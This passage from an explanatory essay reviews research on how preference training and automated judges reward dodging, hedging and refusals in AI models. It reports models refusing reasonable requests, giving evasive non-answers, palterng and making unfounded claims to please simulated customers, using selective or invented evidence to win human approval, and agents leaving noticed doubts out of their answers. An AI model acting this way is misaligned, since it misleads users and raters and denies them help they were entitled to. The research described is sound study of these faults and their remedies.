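| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

Disclaimers did become less common, but the decline was less steady than the averages make it look. The first figure describes only GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its responses, while the other eight models averaged just over 1%. A company's approach to disclaimers seems to affect how often its models include them at least as much as the year does.

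The best evidence that companies control this boilerplate comes from a second test, in which the team showed models 500 mammograms and asked, "What does my mammogram mean?" Of the three versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in 2024, the May version included a disclaimer in 11.7% of its responses, the August version in 1.7% and the November version in none. Human writing about mammograms can't have changed that much in six months. Sharma and colleagues could not tell which changes to the models caused the drop, so OpenAI may have removed the disclaimers on purpose, or they may have disappeared as a side effect of other training.

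A disclaimer is not a non-answer by itself, since a model can include "I am not a doctor" in a response that also explains what the test result means. The count also left out advice to see a doctor. A model that switched from "I am not a doctor" to "Ask your doctor" would therefore appear to have dropped its disclaimers, although the second phrase is more likely to replace an answer.

Sharma and colleagues want developers to include a disclaimer in every medical response, adapted to how serious the case is. The older models' disclaimers did not closely match the risk. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 81% of its responses about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions, where a mistake could easily poison someone.

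## Whether people and automated judges notice a dodge

Preference training can discourage dodging only if raters can tell a dodge from an answer. Psychologists used a staged political debate to test how well people do this, years before anyone rated chatbots.

### One answer to three different questions

Rogers and Norton (2011), in *The Artful Dodger*, ran four experiments that varied the question put to a debater but kept his answer, about universal health care, the same. In the first, 333 people watched a four-minute clip online. The moderator asked one speaker about education, then asked a second speaker for his opinion on either health care or illegal drug use. Afterwards the viewers chose which of four topics the second speaker had been asked about.

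When the question was about health care, 85% of viewers correctly identified its topic. When it was about drugs, only 45% did, and another 40% said it had been about health care. Rogers and Norton gave the text of the answer to 48 other people to read, and 94% of them matched it to health care, so the answer itself was not confusing.

Whether viewers remembered the question depended heavily on what they were trying to do. Of those who heard the drugs question, 39% remembered it when given no special instructions, 25% when judging how much they liked the speakers, and 69% when checking whether the speakers answered. The difference between 39% and 25% is not statistically significant, which Rogers and Norton take as a sign that people judge a speaker's character by default. But with only about 50 people in each group, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two conditions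 are the same.

The viewers who were judging likeability did no better than the 25% expected from guessing at random among four topics. Most of the wrong choices were health care, though, so they weren't random. Only 15% of the viewers who heard the drugs question chose one of the other two topics, about 7% or 8% each, so lucky guesses probably make up a similarly small part of the 45%. Rogers and Norton still think their figures overstate how often people notice a dodge, because nobody watching a real debate gets a list of topics to help them remember the question.

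In the next two experiments, people also rated the speaker. One had 243 people listen to audio and added a question about the War on Terror, a topic much further from health care than drugs are. The other had 275 people watch online and added a version in which the speaker answered the health care question in the same words but with pauses, "um"s and "uh"s.

| Experiment | Question | Delivery | Remembered the question | Rating of the speaker (1–6) |
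|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | Health care | Fluent | 82% | 3.46 |
| Audio | Drugs | Fluent | 54% | 3.28 |
| Audio | War on Terror | Fluent | 70% | 2.75 |
| Video | Health care | Fluent | 84% | 3.31 |
| Video | Health care | Halting | 84% | 2.78 |
| Video | Drugs | Fluent | 67% | 3.24 |

When a speaker answered a question about terrorism with a speech about health care, people noticed the dodge and rated him lower. His rating barely fell when he gave the same speech in answer to a question about drugs. People even rated him higher for that fluent dodge than for a halting answer to the question he was asked.

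People who remembered the question didn't always rate the speaker lower. Among those who heard the terrorism question, people who remembered it rated him much lower (a correlation of −.49). Among those who heard the drugs question, remembering it was almost unrelated to the rating (.08). This second group may have remembered the question without connecting it to the answer, or they may have noticed the dodge and not minded. Noticing a dodge is therefore separate from rating the speaker lower for it, and the experiments measured noticing only indirectly, by whether people remembered the question.

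In the last experiment, 288 people watched the debate, some with the question shown on screen while the speaker talked. Showing the question raised the share who remembered that it was about drugs from 39% to 88%. This is a simple and effective fix, although people who had just spent a minute looking at a question would remember it better whether or not they compared it with the answer. Rogers and Norton warn that the vague captions broadcasters use, such as "the economy", could help a dodger because more answers fit them.

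These percentages can vary from one experiment to another. In one video experiment, 39% of viewers remembered the drugs question without help, compared with 67% in another that used the same clips.

### Reading a chat instead of watching a debate

A chatbot's user is better placed to notice a dodge than a debate audience. The question usually stays in view, and the user can reread the response and knows what they wanted to find out. People who rate responses for a developer may be reading somebody else's question after dozens of others that day, and a long response may push the question off the screen. But they usually compare two responses, and seeing a proper answer next to a dodge makes it much clearer what the dodge leaves out.

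The kind of dodge also differs. A chatbot is more likely to respond to "Which of these two dishwashers is more reliable?" with a well-organised guide to choosing a dishwasher than to answer a question about drugs with a speech about health care. Every sentence in the guide is relevant, so a rater has to notice that the answer is missing. Rogers and Norton did not test this kind of dodge.

Raters notice when a response is blatantly off-topic. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers rate pairs of model responses, and in some pairs one response had been written for a different prompt. The workers rated that response below the other one more than 97% of the time. But these pairs were attention checks, which are meant to be easy. They resemble the speech about health care given in answer to a question about terrorism, so we can learn little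 from them about harder cases like the dishwasher guide.

### What people mark down

Hosking and colleagues also looked at which faults lower a response's score. One group of workers checked 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides) for ten faults, and a separate group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and much more than factual errors did.

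Part of the reason is probably that refusals are easy to see. On a measure similar to kappa, agreement between workers was 0.94 on whether a response was a refusal and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. Dodges should be harder to spot than refusals, because the rater has to work out what the question asked for and then look for it in the response, but easier to spot than factual errors, which take research to check.

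A confident tone makes errors harder to see. When Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write authoritatively, crowdworkers missed more of the factual errors that the researchers found by checking carefully. When the models wrote cautiously, the workers thought there were more errors than usual, although the texts contained fewer.

The largest set of votes on refusals comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people give a prompt to two models and vote for the better response. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, trained a classifier to sort the responses in 49,938 of these contests. One category, technical refusals, covers responses in which the model says it lacks the ability or the information, so it includes many abstentions. A normal response wins only 36% of the time because contests can end in a tie.

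| Response | Wins overall | Wins against a normal response |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | – |
| Attempted answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 27% |
| Attempted answer with a technical disclaimer | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Voters were slightly more forgiving of ethical refusals when OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt as harmful (the refusals won 11% of the time, compared with 7% otherwise). Some of their irritation was fair, since 70% of the ethical refusals were to prompts the tool had not flagged, such as requests for jokes or for ways to cheat in video games.

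The table doesn't list dodges separately because the classifier detects only refusals and disclaimers, so it would label a smooth paragraph that misses the question as normal. The differences between refusals are the best hint of how dodges would do. Longer ethical refusals won more often, by about 9 percentage points for each standard deviation of length, and so, to a lesser extent, did refusals whose wording was closer to the prompt. A good dodge has both qualities, but so does a refusal that explains itself, which may deserve its extra votes.

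In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. The 599 participants each rated 18 responses. Some responses were true, some were false, and for most participants two or four were refusals. Refusals without a reason scored about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction. Adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised this to 1.9 when there were two refusals, but had no significant effect when there were four. Refusals did not lead participants to rate the system's other answers as more accurate, but they also hardly changed participants' opinion of the system as a whole.

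These ratings come from people who had no real need for the answers. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) instead examines what users did in logs of real conversations. The same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes complies with a nearly identical one, which creates a natural experiment. In 7 of the 13 sets of conversations large enough for a precise estimate, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect, and one of them had a positive estimate, which Kireyev attributes to users who kept retrying the request. This measure would have the same problem with dodges, because a user who writes "That's not what I asked" has also sent another message.

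The evidence on softer kinds of non-answer is similar. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a user study of refusals, compared several kinds of refusal with full compliance and found that direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least negative. Partial compliance resembles OpenAI's safe completions and can be a dodge for the same reason.

Raters' dislike of hedging is milder. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four datasets of compared responses for expressions of uncertainty such as "I'm not sure". These appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so raters mostly favoured statements with neither.

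Human raters can prefer a dodge, as one comparison from Anthropic's collection of human ratings shows. The user asked for some of the best book series of all time. In the first response, the assistant said it was "not well-read enough to know" and offered to ask about the user's tastes. In the second, it began "I'd like to think about this a little" and asked whether the user had a particular story in mind. The rater preferred the second response. Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) reproduce the exchange in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* because their own software had chosen the first.

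Neither response names a book. The rater had to pick one of them, so a stalling response counts as a win in the log. This is only one comparison, and the rater may have preferred the shorter text. But a model trained on many comparisons like this would not be rewarded for admitting ignorance.

People clearly punish open refusals. The debate experiments and the votes on longer refusals suggest that people punish dodges less, but none of these rating studies directly compared an answer, a refusal and a dodge.

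### Automated judges

The software that disagreed with the rater about book series is an extreme case. Hauptvogel and colleagues built it from simple rules about features such as length, readability, vocabulary and sentiment, none of which checks whether a response contains the requested information. For a prompt asking for the year Nebraska joined the union, it chose "What year?" over "1867".

Reward models and LLM judges understand text far better than this, but style can still mislead them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite responses so that they differed mainly in one quality, such as vagueness. For example, a specific response about the benefits of exercise mentions visceral fat, inflammation and diabetes, while the vague version says that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being". For each quality, three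 people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the scores from four reward models.

On vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs, about the rate expected by chance. Three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since superseded) also favoured vague responses more than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a vague claim is harder to prove false, so it attracts less criticism in reward models' training data.

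This is good evidence that some automated judges reward vagueness, though most of the test questions were about language-processing research and all four reward models were trained on the same collection of comparisons. It is less direct evidence about dodging, since the vague response about exercise does answer the question, though poorly.

A second paper by Pasch, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), found that LLM judges rate ethical refusals more favourably than users do, while the two roughly agree about technical refusals. Replacing human raters with an LLM judge could therefore reduce a model's penalty for refusing on ethical grounds, but not for admitting it doesn't know.

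*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of LLM judges, cites research in which "null models", which give the same response to every question, achieved high win rates on automatic benchmarks. Other researchers reported in 2025 that some judges accepted responses that were practically empty. These responses were found by looking for texts that would fool a judge, so an ordinary dodge might not do as well. Still, a judge that gives a constant response a high score can't be reliably checking it against the question.

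Developers have some remedies. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six judges on 11 kinds of bias and found that the best ones generally gave biased responses lower scores than clean versions. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained a reward model on extra pairs in which the vague, padded or flattering version was marked as worse. Across the five qualities they studied, its average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Newer judges may well do better, though even recent ones have differed widely in how evasive they rated the same managers.

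### What an unnoticed dodge does to the reward

Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the scores of two responses into a probability that one will beat the other. If responses A and B have rewards *r*_A and *r*_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Rearranging this gives

log [P / (1 − P)] = *r*_A − *r*_B

The left-hand side is the log-odds that A wins, so only the difference between the rewards matters. If the rewards are equal, A wins half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, A wins about 73% of the time.

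Zhou and colleagues gave an open reward model questions about capital cities, followed by openings such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and uncertain ones −1.86. If we read the scores as Bradley–Terry rewards, the gap of 5.89 means a plain opening would beat an uncertain one more than 99% of the time. The human raters' bias against uncertainty was much weaker, although judging an opening without its answer is an odd task.

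Now suppose that raters compare a dodge with a correct answer. If they notice the dodge, it wins 20% of the time. If they don't, it wins 60% of the time, perhaps because it is warmer and better written. When a share *d* of raters notice, the dodge wins

0.2*d* + 0.6(1 − *d*) = 0.6 − 0.4*d*

of the comparisons. The 20% and 60% are invented. The detection rates in the table come from the first debate experiment, treating memory of the question as detection.

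| What raters are doing | Notice the dodge | Dodge wins | Reward of the dodge minus reward of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging likeability | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| Nothing in particular | 39% | 44% | −0.22 |
| Checking for an answer | 69% | 32% | −0.74 |

The reward model is trained on which response each rater preferred, but not on whether the rater noticed the dodge, so it fits the average preference across raters. If 25% of raters notice the dodge, the model learns to score it the same as the answer.

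Everyone notices an honest "I don't know," so it has no such protection. Suppose it also wins 20% of the time against the correct answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its reward is then 1.39 below the answer's, and the dodge would beat it 76% of the time when 39% of raters notice dodges and 66% of the time when 69% do. Under these assumptions, more careful raters shrink the dodge's advantage, but the two become equal only if every rater notices every dodge.

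The example depends heavily on the assumption that raters punish the dodges they notice. The people who remembered the drugs question didn't rate the speaker any lower, and if raters are that tolerant, telling them to look out for dodges would help much less. If noticed dodges won 50% of the time instead of 20%, dodges overall would win more than half of their comparisons at all three detection rates.

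### Instructions for raters

Raters asked which response is better or more helpful may judge responses much as a debate audience judges a speaker. The experiments suggest first asking raters whether each response gives the requested information, with the full question displayed next to it. Telling viewers to check for an answer raised detection of dodges from 39% to 69%, and displaying the question raised memory of the question even further.

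It may help to have one person answer that question and another give the overall score. Hosking and colleagues found that their workers' general impression of a response affected how they judged particular faults. They marked responses written for another prompt as less factual, although answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a statement false.

Raters also need instructions for handling a dodge once they find one. A developer who wants a model to admit ignorance has to tell raters to rank an honest "I don't know" above a paragraph that hides the same ignorance, because without that instruction they seem to prefer the paragraph. Raters should also be able to mark that neither response answers the question, so that neither response to the request for a good book series is recorded as the better one.

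A developer could give an LLM judge similar instructions and require it to quote the words that give the requested information before scoring the answer. For the dishwasher guide, the judge would have to quote a sentence saying which machine is more reliable, and a person could quickly check whether the guide contains it. The requirement would suit factual questions and requests for a verdict better than open-ended conversation, where, as Rogers and Norton point out, people often make good connections that are irrelevant to the question.

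## What preference training does to evasion

OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2022 that their raters had probably helped make their assistants noncommittal. Later experiments found that training on ratings can also make a model stop admitting what it doesn't know, and that vague and misleading language can increase at the same time.

### InstructGPT and the pumpkin

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample responses for fine-tuning, then ranked four to nine of the model's responses to each prompt. OpenAI trained a reward model on every pair of responses in each ranking.

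The tuned model answered questions better than GPT-3 by most measures. Raters preferred its responses 85% of the time, and it gave truthful and informative answers to *TruthfulQA* questions about twice as often. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, it made things up in 21% of responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

But InstructGPT also hedged on easy questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. It listed the unknown factors, including what the pumpkin was made of, and suggested only in its last sentence that the pumpkin might crack or be obliterated. GPT-3's answer was that the pumpkin was a strong magnet and the ball would bounce off. InstructGPT's response is closer to the truth, and a generous coder would say that it eventually answers the question.

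Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the hedging came partly from their own instructions, which told raters to reward "epistemic humility". Raters may then have favoured hedged responses in general, and the reward model may have learned the same preference. This is plausible, but the contractors' sample responses could also have contained hedges. The pumpkin question doesn't show how common the problem was, because the researchers chose it to illustrate a fault.

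The instructions for the final evaluation do distinguish humility from evasion. Under them, a response to someone who asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail should reject the premise, and "It's not totally clear" is a bad answer. InstructGPT made a very similar mistake when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It said there was no clear answer but many theories, and described several. A rater told to reward humility could easily give that response credit for its caution.

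### Anthropic's evasive assistant

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected two sets of ratings for an early Anthropic assistant. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the better of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to get the model to do something harmful, such as help plan a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response.

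The harmlessness ratings were good at teaching the model what to avoid, but they could also reward poor ways of declining. If one response explains how to get into a vault and the other changes the subject, the second is preferred because it is less harmful. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that asking raters to pick the more harmful response was probably "not ideal for teaching good behavior".

They also found that a reward model trained mainly on one set of ratings did much worse than chance on the other. A reward model that picks the more helpful response less than half the time is systematically favouring the less helpful one, not just ignoring helpfulness. Training on a mixture of both sets largely fixed this. Crowdworkers preferred the finished assistant's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time.

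*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that the assistant still often refused to answer controversial questions, and that after one objectionable request it could get stuck giving evasive responses for the rest of the conversation. The paper attributes this to crowdworkers having rewarded evasive responses to harmful prompts. This is strong evidence that ratings can teach a model not to answer, because it comes from the people who collected the ratings and trained the model. But the paper uses "evasive" broadly. Its example of a harmless but useless assistant is one that says "I don't know" to every question, so many of these evasive responses were probably open refusals or abstentions.

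Constitutional AI was their attempt to fix this. It replaces human ratings of harmlessness with a model's own judgments, guided by about ten written principles:

1. A model trained only to be helpful responds to a harmful request, usually by complying.
2. The same model criticises its response in light of one of the principles and rewrites it. It can repeat this several times with different principles.
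3. The developers fine-tune a model on the rewritten responses.
4. The fine-tuned model writes pairs of responses to harmful requests, and a model chooses the better one in each pair according to a principle.
5. A reward model learns from these choices and from human ratings of helpfulness, and the developers use it for preference training.

In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The first response recommends an app, and the rewritten one says that hacking in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The rewritten response is a non-reply by Bull's criteria, but the user knows that the model has declined and why.

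Crowdworkers preferred the new assistant to ones trained on the earlier harmlessness ratings, partly because Bai and colleagues had told them to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The researchers say this instruction also explains why the older assistant's harmlessness score was not further above that of a model trained only to be helpful. A developer can therefore remove some of the reward for evasion just by changing the instructions given to raters.

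### Training a shop assistant to please customers

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues used a simulated online shop to test the same models before and after preference training. A customer sees three products and their prices, and asks which of them has a particular feature. The assistant can see more information about each product, although some entries may be missing. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios, in which the cheapest product has the feature, lacks it, or has no information listed about it. They varied the cheapest product because a customer would be happiest to hear that it has the feature, so an honest "no" or "I don't know" would be especially disappointing.

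The models were Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, two small open models from Meta. Training rewarded them for the customer's immediate satisfaction. Another language model then classified what the assistant said about the feature. The table gives the results for Llama 3 before and after training.

| What the assistant's information said | Claimed the product had the feature | Said it was unknown or uncertain | Said the product lacked it |
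|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

When the information was missing, the share of the model's responses that stated this fell from 62.3% before training to 9.7% afterwards. For Llama 2, the share fell from 61.7% to 10.9%.

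The training also made a "yes" from the assistant nearly uninformative. The three versions are equally common, so 33% of the products are listed as having the feature. Before training, about 73% of the assistant's claims that a product had the feature were about products listed as having it. After training, the figure was 39%, barely above 33%.

The model might have become worse at reading the product information, but a second measurement suggests otherwise. Liang and colleagues asked the model a separate multiple-choice question about each feature and recorded the probability *p* that it gave to the feature being present. They compared this with its claim to the customer, *y*, which is 1 if it said the product had the feature and 0 if it said the product did not. Their "Bullshit Index" is

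BI = 1 − |*r*(*p*, *y*)|

where *r* is the point-biserial correlation, a version of the ordinary correlation for cases where one variable has only two values:

*r*(*p*, *y*) = [(μ₁ − μ₀) / σ] √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the averages of *p* when the model claimed "yes" and "no", σ is the standard deviation of *p*, and *q* is the share of "yes" claims. An index near 1 means the claims are almost unrelated to the model's private estimates. An index near 0 means the claims either closely follow the estimates or consistently say the opposite, because the formula ignores the sign of the correlation. Training raised the index by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model could still tell which features were present, but that what it told customers depended much less on this.

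### What replaced the admissions

Most of the lost admissions became unfounded claims that the product had the feature. Those are direct answers, so a count of non-answers would show an improvement. But vague and misleading language also increased. In one conversation, a customer needed a television with an OLED display. Before training, the assistant said the panel type wasn't specified for two of the three televisions and the third was an ordinary LED set. After training, it said the first two "could potentially deliver superior picture quality with deeper blacks". This is a dodge because it sounds like a yes but doesn't say whether either television is OLED.

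Liang and colleagues had a language model label four kinds of misleading language in the responses. The responses came from the shop scenario, from 2,400 other scenarios in which the tested model plays one of 100 assistants, such as a car salesperson or financial adviser, and from a set of political prompts. The table shows the increases after preference training.

| Kind of language | Shop | Other assistant roles | Political prompts |
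|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | +39.8% | +9.4% | +6.1% |
| Weasel words, such as "may" or "some experts say" | +26.8% | +9.9% | +9.8% |
| Paltering (true but misleading statements) | +57.8% | +7.9% | +4.1% |
| Unverified claims | +55.6% | +9.4% | +4.2% |

The increases were much smaller outside the shop, where the models had not been trained. Weasel words rose most on the political prompts, as we would expect if a vague response is the safest way to please people who disagree with each other. They were also the most common fault when the researchers gave political questions to five commercial and open models. When asked for political opinions, those models used weasel words in 36% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 83% (GPT-4o mini) of responses. There were no versions of these models from before preference training to compare, so the results don't show that the training was responsible.

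After training, paltering harmed customers' decisions the most. In a regression that separated the effects of the four kinds of language, paltering lowered the study's rating of how good the purchase was by an estimated 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards. Weasel words did a little harm before training and no clear harm afterwards. Customers may learn to discount "might" more easily than a true statement that leaves out the important fact.

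The results for admissions and false claims are the most reliable, because the researchers knew what the assistant's information said. The labels for misleading language are much less certain. When 1,200 people judged whether responses contained the four kinds of misleading language, their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 and was lowest for weasel words. The judge model matched the majority human vote 70–90% of the time, and always did when at least 80% of people agreed. But the majority vote is a weak standard when the ten people voting barely agree with one another. The judge's errors could also favour one version, for example if it labels enthusiastic responses more harshly.

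The training also rewarded only immediate satisfaction in a shop, whereas commercial developers combine ratings with checks of factual accuracy and tests of honesty, among other things. Both models are small and several years old. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of reward can remove honest abstentions and increase dodges at the same time, but it is a poor guide to how much of either has happened in current models.

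### Rewards for committing to an answer

Kalai and colleagues also expect fewer abstentions after training, but they attribute this to tests that reward guessing. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they checked, nine mark each response right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but under its instructions an "I don't know" could still score lower than a response with some made-up facts.

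When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Training may also make it harder to tell when a model should abstain. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart showing that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. After reinforcement learning, its probabilities matched its accuracy less closely.

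This argument is about incentives, and benchmark scores are not the same as the reward in preference training. It also has to be reconciled with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that tuned versions of Llama 3.1 abstained more than the base model on most kinds of unanswerable question. Developers can teach abstention if they want to, but the benchmarks give them little reason to, and a model that abstains more may look worse than a rival that guesses.

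Human ratings can have a similar effect. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave a model long passages and questions with two possible answers. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it, and people had three minutes to judge whether the answer was right. When the researchers trained the model on a reward based on votes from Chatbot Arena, human approval rose by 9.4 percentage points but the model's accuracy hardly changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% after. The trained model had learned to support its wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

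The model in that experiment couldn't abstain or dodge because the format required a choice, so preference training made its answers more convincing. In the simulated shop, where the assistant could say anything, preference training increased both false claims and vague ones. What a model says instead of an honest "I don't know" seems to depend partly on which other responses the task allows.

### Recent agents leave out their doubts

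Newer models still often give a wrong answer without admitting any doubt. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, tested agents, systems in which a language model can search the web and use other tools over many steps. They chose questions on which the underlying model confidently held a wrong belief, then measured how many of the agent's wrong final answers acknowledged any uncertainty. The table gives the results for MoNaCo, a set of questions that require a lot of searching, both with the usual instructions and with an added sentence asking the model to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts.

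| Agent and model | Usual instructions | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 1.6% | 60.7% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.9% | 60.8% |
| Qwen-Agent with Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7% | 44.9% |

The agents had often noticed the problem. On another set of search questions, Claude Code recognised conflicting information as it worked with an F1 score of 90%, but when its final answer was wrong, it often didn't mention the conflict there. Across the agents and tasks, the more accurate systems tended to admit uncertainty in a smaller share of their wrong answers.

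Sun and colleagues suggest that training rewards commitment, which fits these results, but they did not compare models before and after preference training. The software that runs the agent could also drop a doubt raised in an early step before it reaches the final answer. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may behave differently. The large effect of one added sentence does show that the models could express uncertainty and usually didn't.

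*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested which kinds of question 20 models avoid when they have a choice. All 20 tended strongly to avoid requests for product recommendations and ethical judgments, and the models also avoided questions that called for an uncomfortable truth. Direct answers to these questions are the most likely to disappoint somebody, so the pattern is consistent with training to please raters, but also with developers' rules about controversial subjects. Choosing another question differs from dodging one, since a user normally asks only one question and the model has to respond to it.

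### How people and models answer the same questions

Developers' tests rarely include answers from people, so they can't show whether a model is more evasive than a person would be. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) make this comparison for personal advice in *Social Sycophancy*. For their test, ELEPHANT, they collected 3,027 requests for advice that people had already answered, gave them to eight models, and had GPT-4o label all the responses.

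| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Uses indirect language, such as hedges and tentative suggestions | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only indirect action, such as coping or thinking differently | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the assumptions behind the request | 90% | 60% |
| Offers emotional reassurance | 76% | 22% |

GPT-4o used indirect language in 98% of its responses, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 80% and Gemini 1.5 Flash in 55%. All three are now old models. GPT-4o's labels matched the majority label from three human annotators more than 83% of the time, so labelling errors can't explain most of the gap between models and people.

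Indirect language can still answer the question, as "You might find it helpful to leave him" does. The second row is closer to evasion. One person wrote about a boyfriend they no longer believed, and a human adviser replied, "End it." GPT-4o suggested open communication and encouraging him to get professional help. If the person wanted to know whether to stay, this advice looks practical but avoids the question. But it could be good advice, and strangers online may be too quick to recommend breaking up.

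To investigate the cause, Cheng and colleagues examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred responses used significantly more indirect language and emotional reassurance than the rejected ones, but the two groups did not differ in recommending indirect action or accepting the person's assumptions. Training on these comparisons could therefore teach a model to soften its wording, but it doesn't explain why models so often recommend indirect action.

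Automated ratings can also favour hedged wording. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined VLFeedback, a collection of responses about images, with ratings from GPT-4V. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred responses contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. Most of this gap came from responses that hedged repeatedly, since the share of responses with any hedge differed much less (60.6% compared with 55.5%). Some of these hedges are reasonable, since "her expression suggests that she is tired" describes a photograph better than a flat statement that she is.

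Zhou and colleagues found the opposite in four other datasets, where expressions of uncertainty were slightly more common in the rejected texts. Raters may like a tentative tone in relationship advice and dislike it in a factual answer, and a model acting as judge may rate such answers differently from human raters. A developer would have to check the particular comparisons used to train a model to know whether preference training will increase hedging.

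### Changing the reward

The most direct remedy for guessing is to make a wrong answer cost something. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*. A right answer gets 1 point, "I don't know" gets 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

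points from answering, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 95% sure expects to gain half a point by answering, while one that is 80% sure expects to lose a full point and should abstain. They want developers to use this scoring in the main benchmarks, because a separate honesty test is easy to ignore if every other test rewards guessing.

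The scheme has no rule for dodges. A vague paragraph that the grader treats as an abstention gets the same score as an honest "I don't know" and may please users more. Scoring dodges as wrong answers would remove this advantage, if the grader can recognise them.

The agent tests show how much the choice of score matters. The added sentence reduced GPT-5's accuracy on MoNaCo from 30.1% to 23.2%, so it would look like a mistake on an ordinary benchmark. Suppose instead that a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and a wrong answer that acknowledges uncertainty scores zero. GPT-5's average score then rises from about −0.39 to −0.07. This calculation is rough, partly because MoNaCo gives partial credit for some numerical answers. It also assumes that GPT-5 expressed no doubt about its right answers. If it expressed doubt about right and wrong answers equally often, and the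 doubted right answers also scored zero, its average would still rise, to about −0.21.

Another remedy is to delay the rating. A customer who hears that a cheap television probably has the right display may be delighted, then much less pleased after unpacking it. *RLHS* (2025), which shares several authors with the later *Machine Bullshit*, shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate the assistant. In three kinds of advice task and in experiments with people, users got better results from assistants trained this way than from those trained on immediate feedback, and their satisfaction stayed high. Some evidence also suggested that the improvement carried over to other tasks.

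Delayed ratings should discourage any dodge that leads to a bad decision. They would help less with questions that have no practical consequence, such as when a treaty was signed. They also depend on a realistic simulation, and the researchers expect more difficulty with situations that unfold over several stages.

Developers can also change what raters look for, as Anthropic did with its crowdworkers. If raters first check whether a response contains the requested information, dodges should score lower. But without a separate category for an honest "I don't know", this would push the model back towards guessing.

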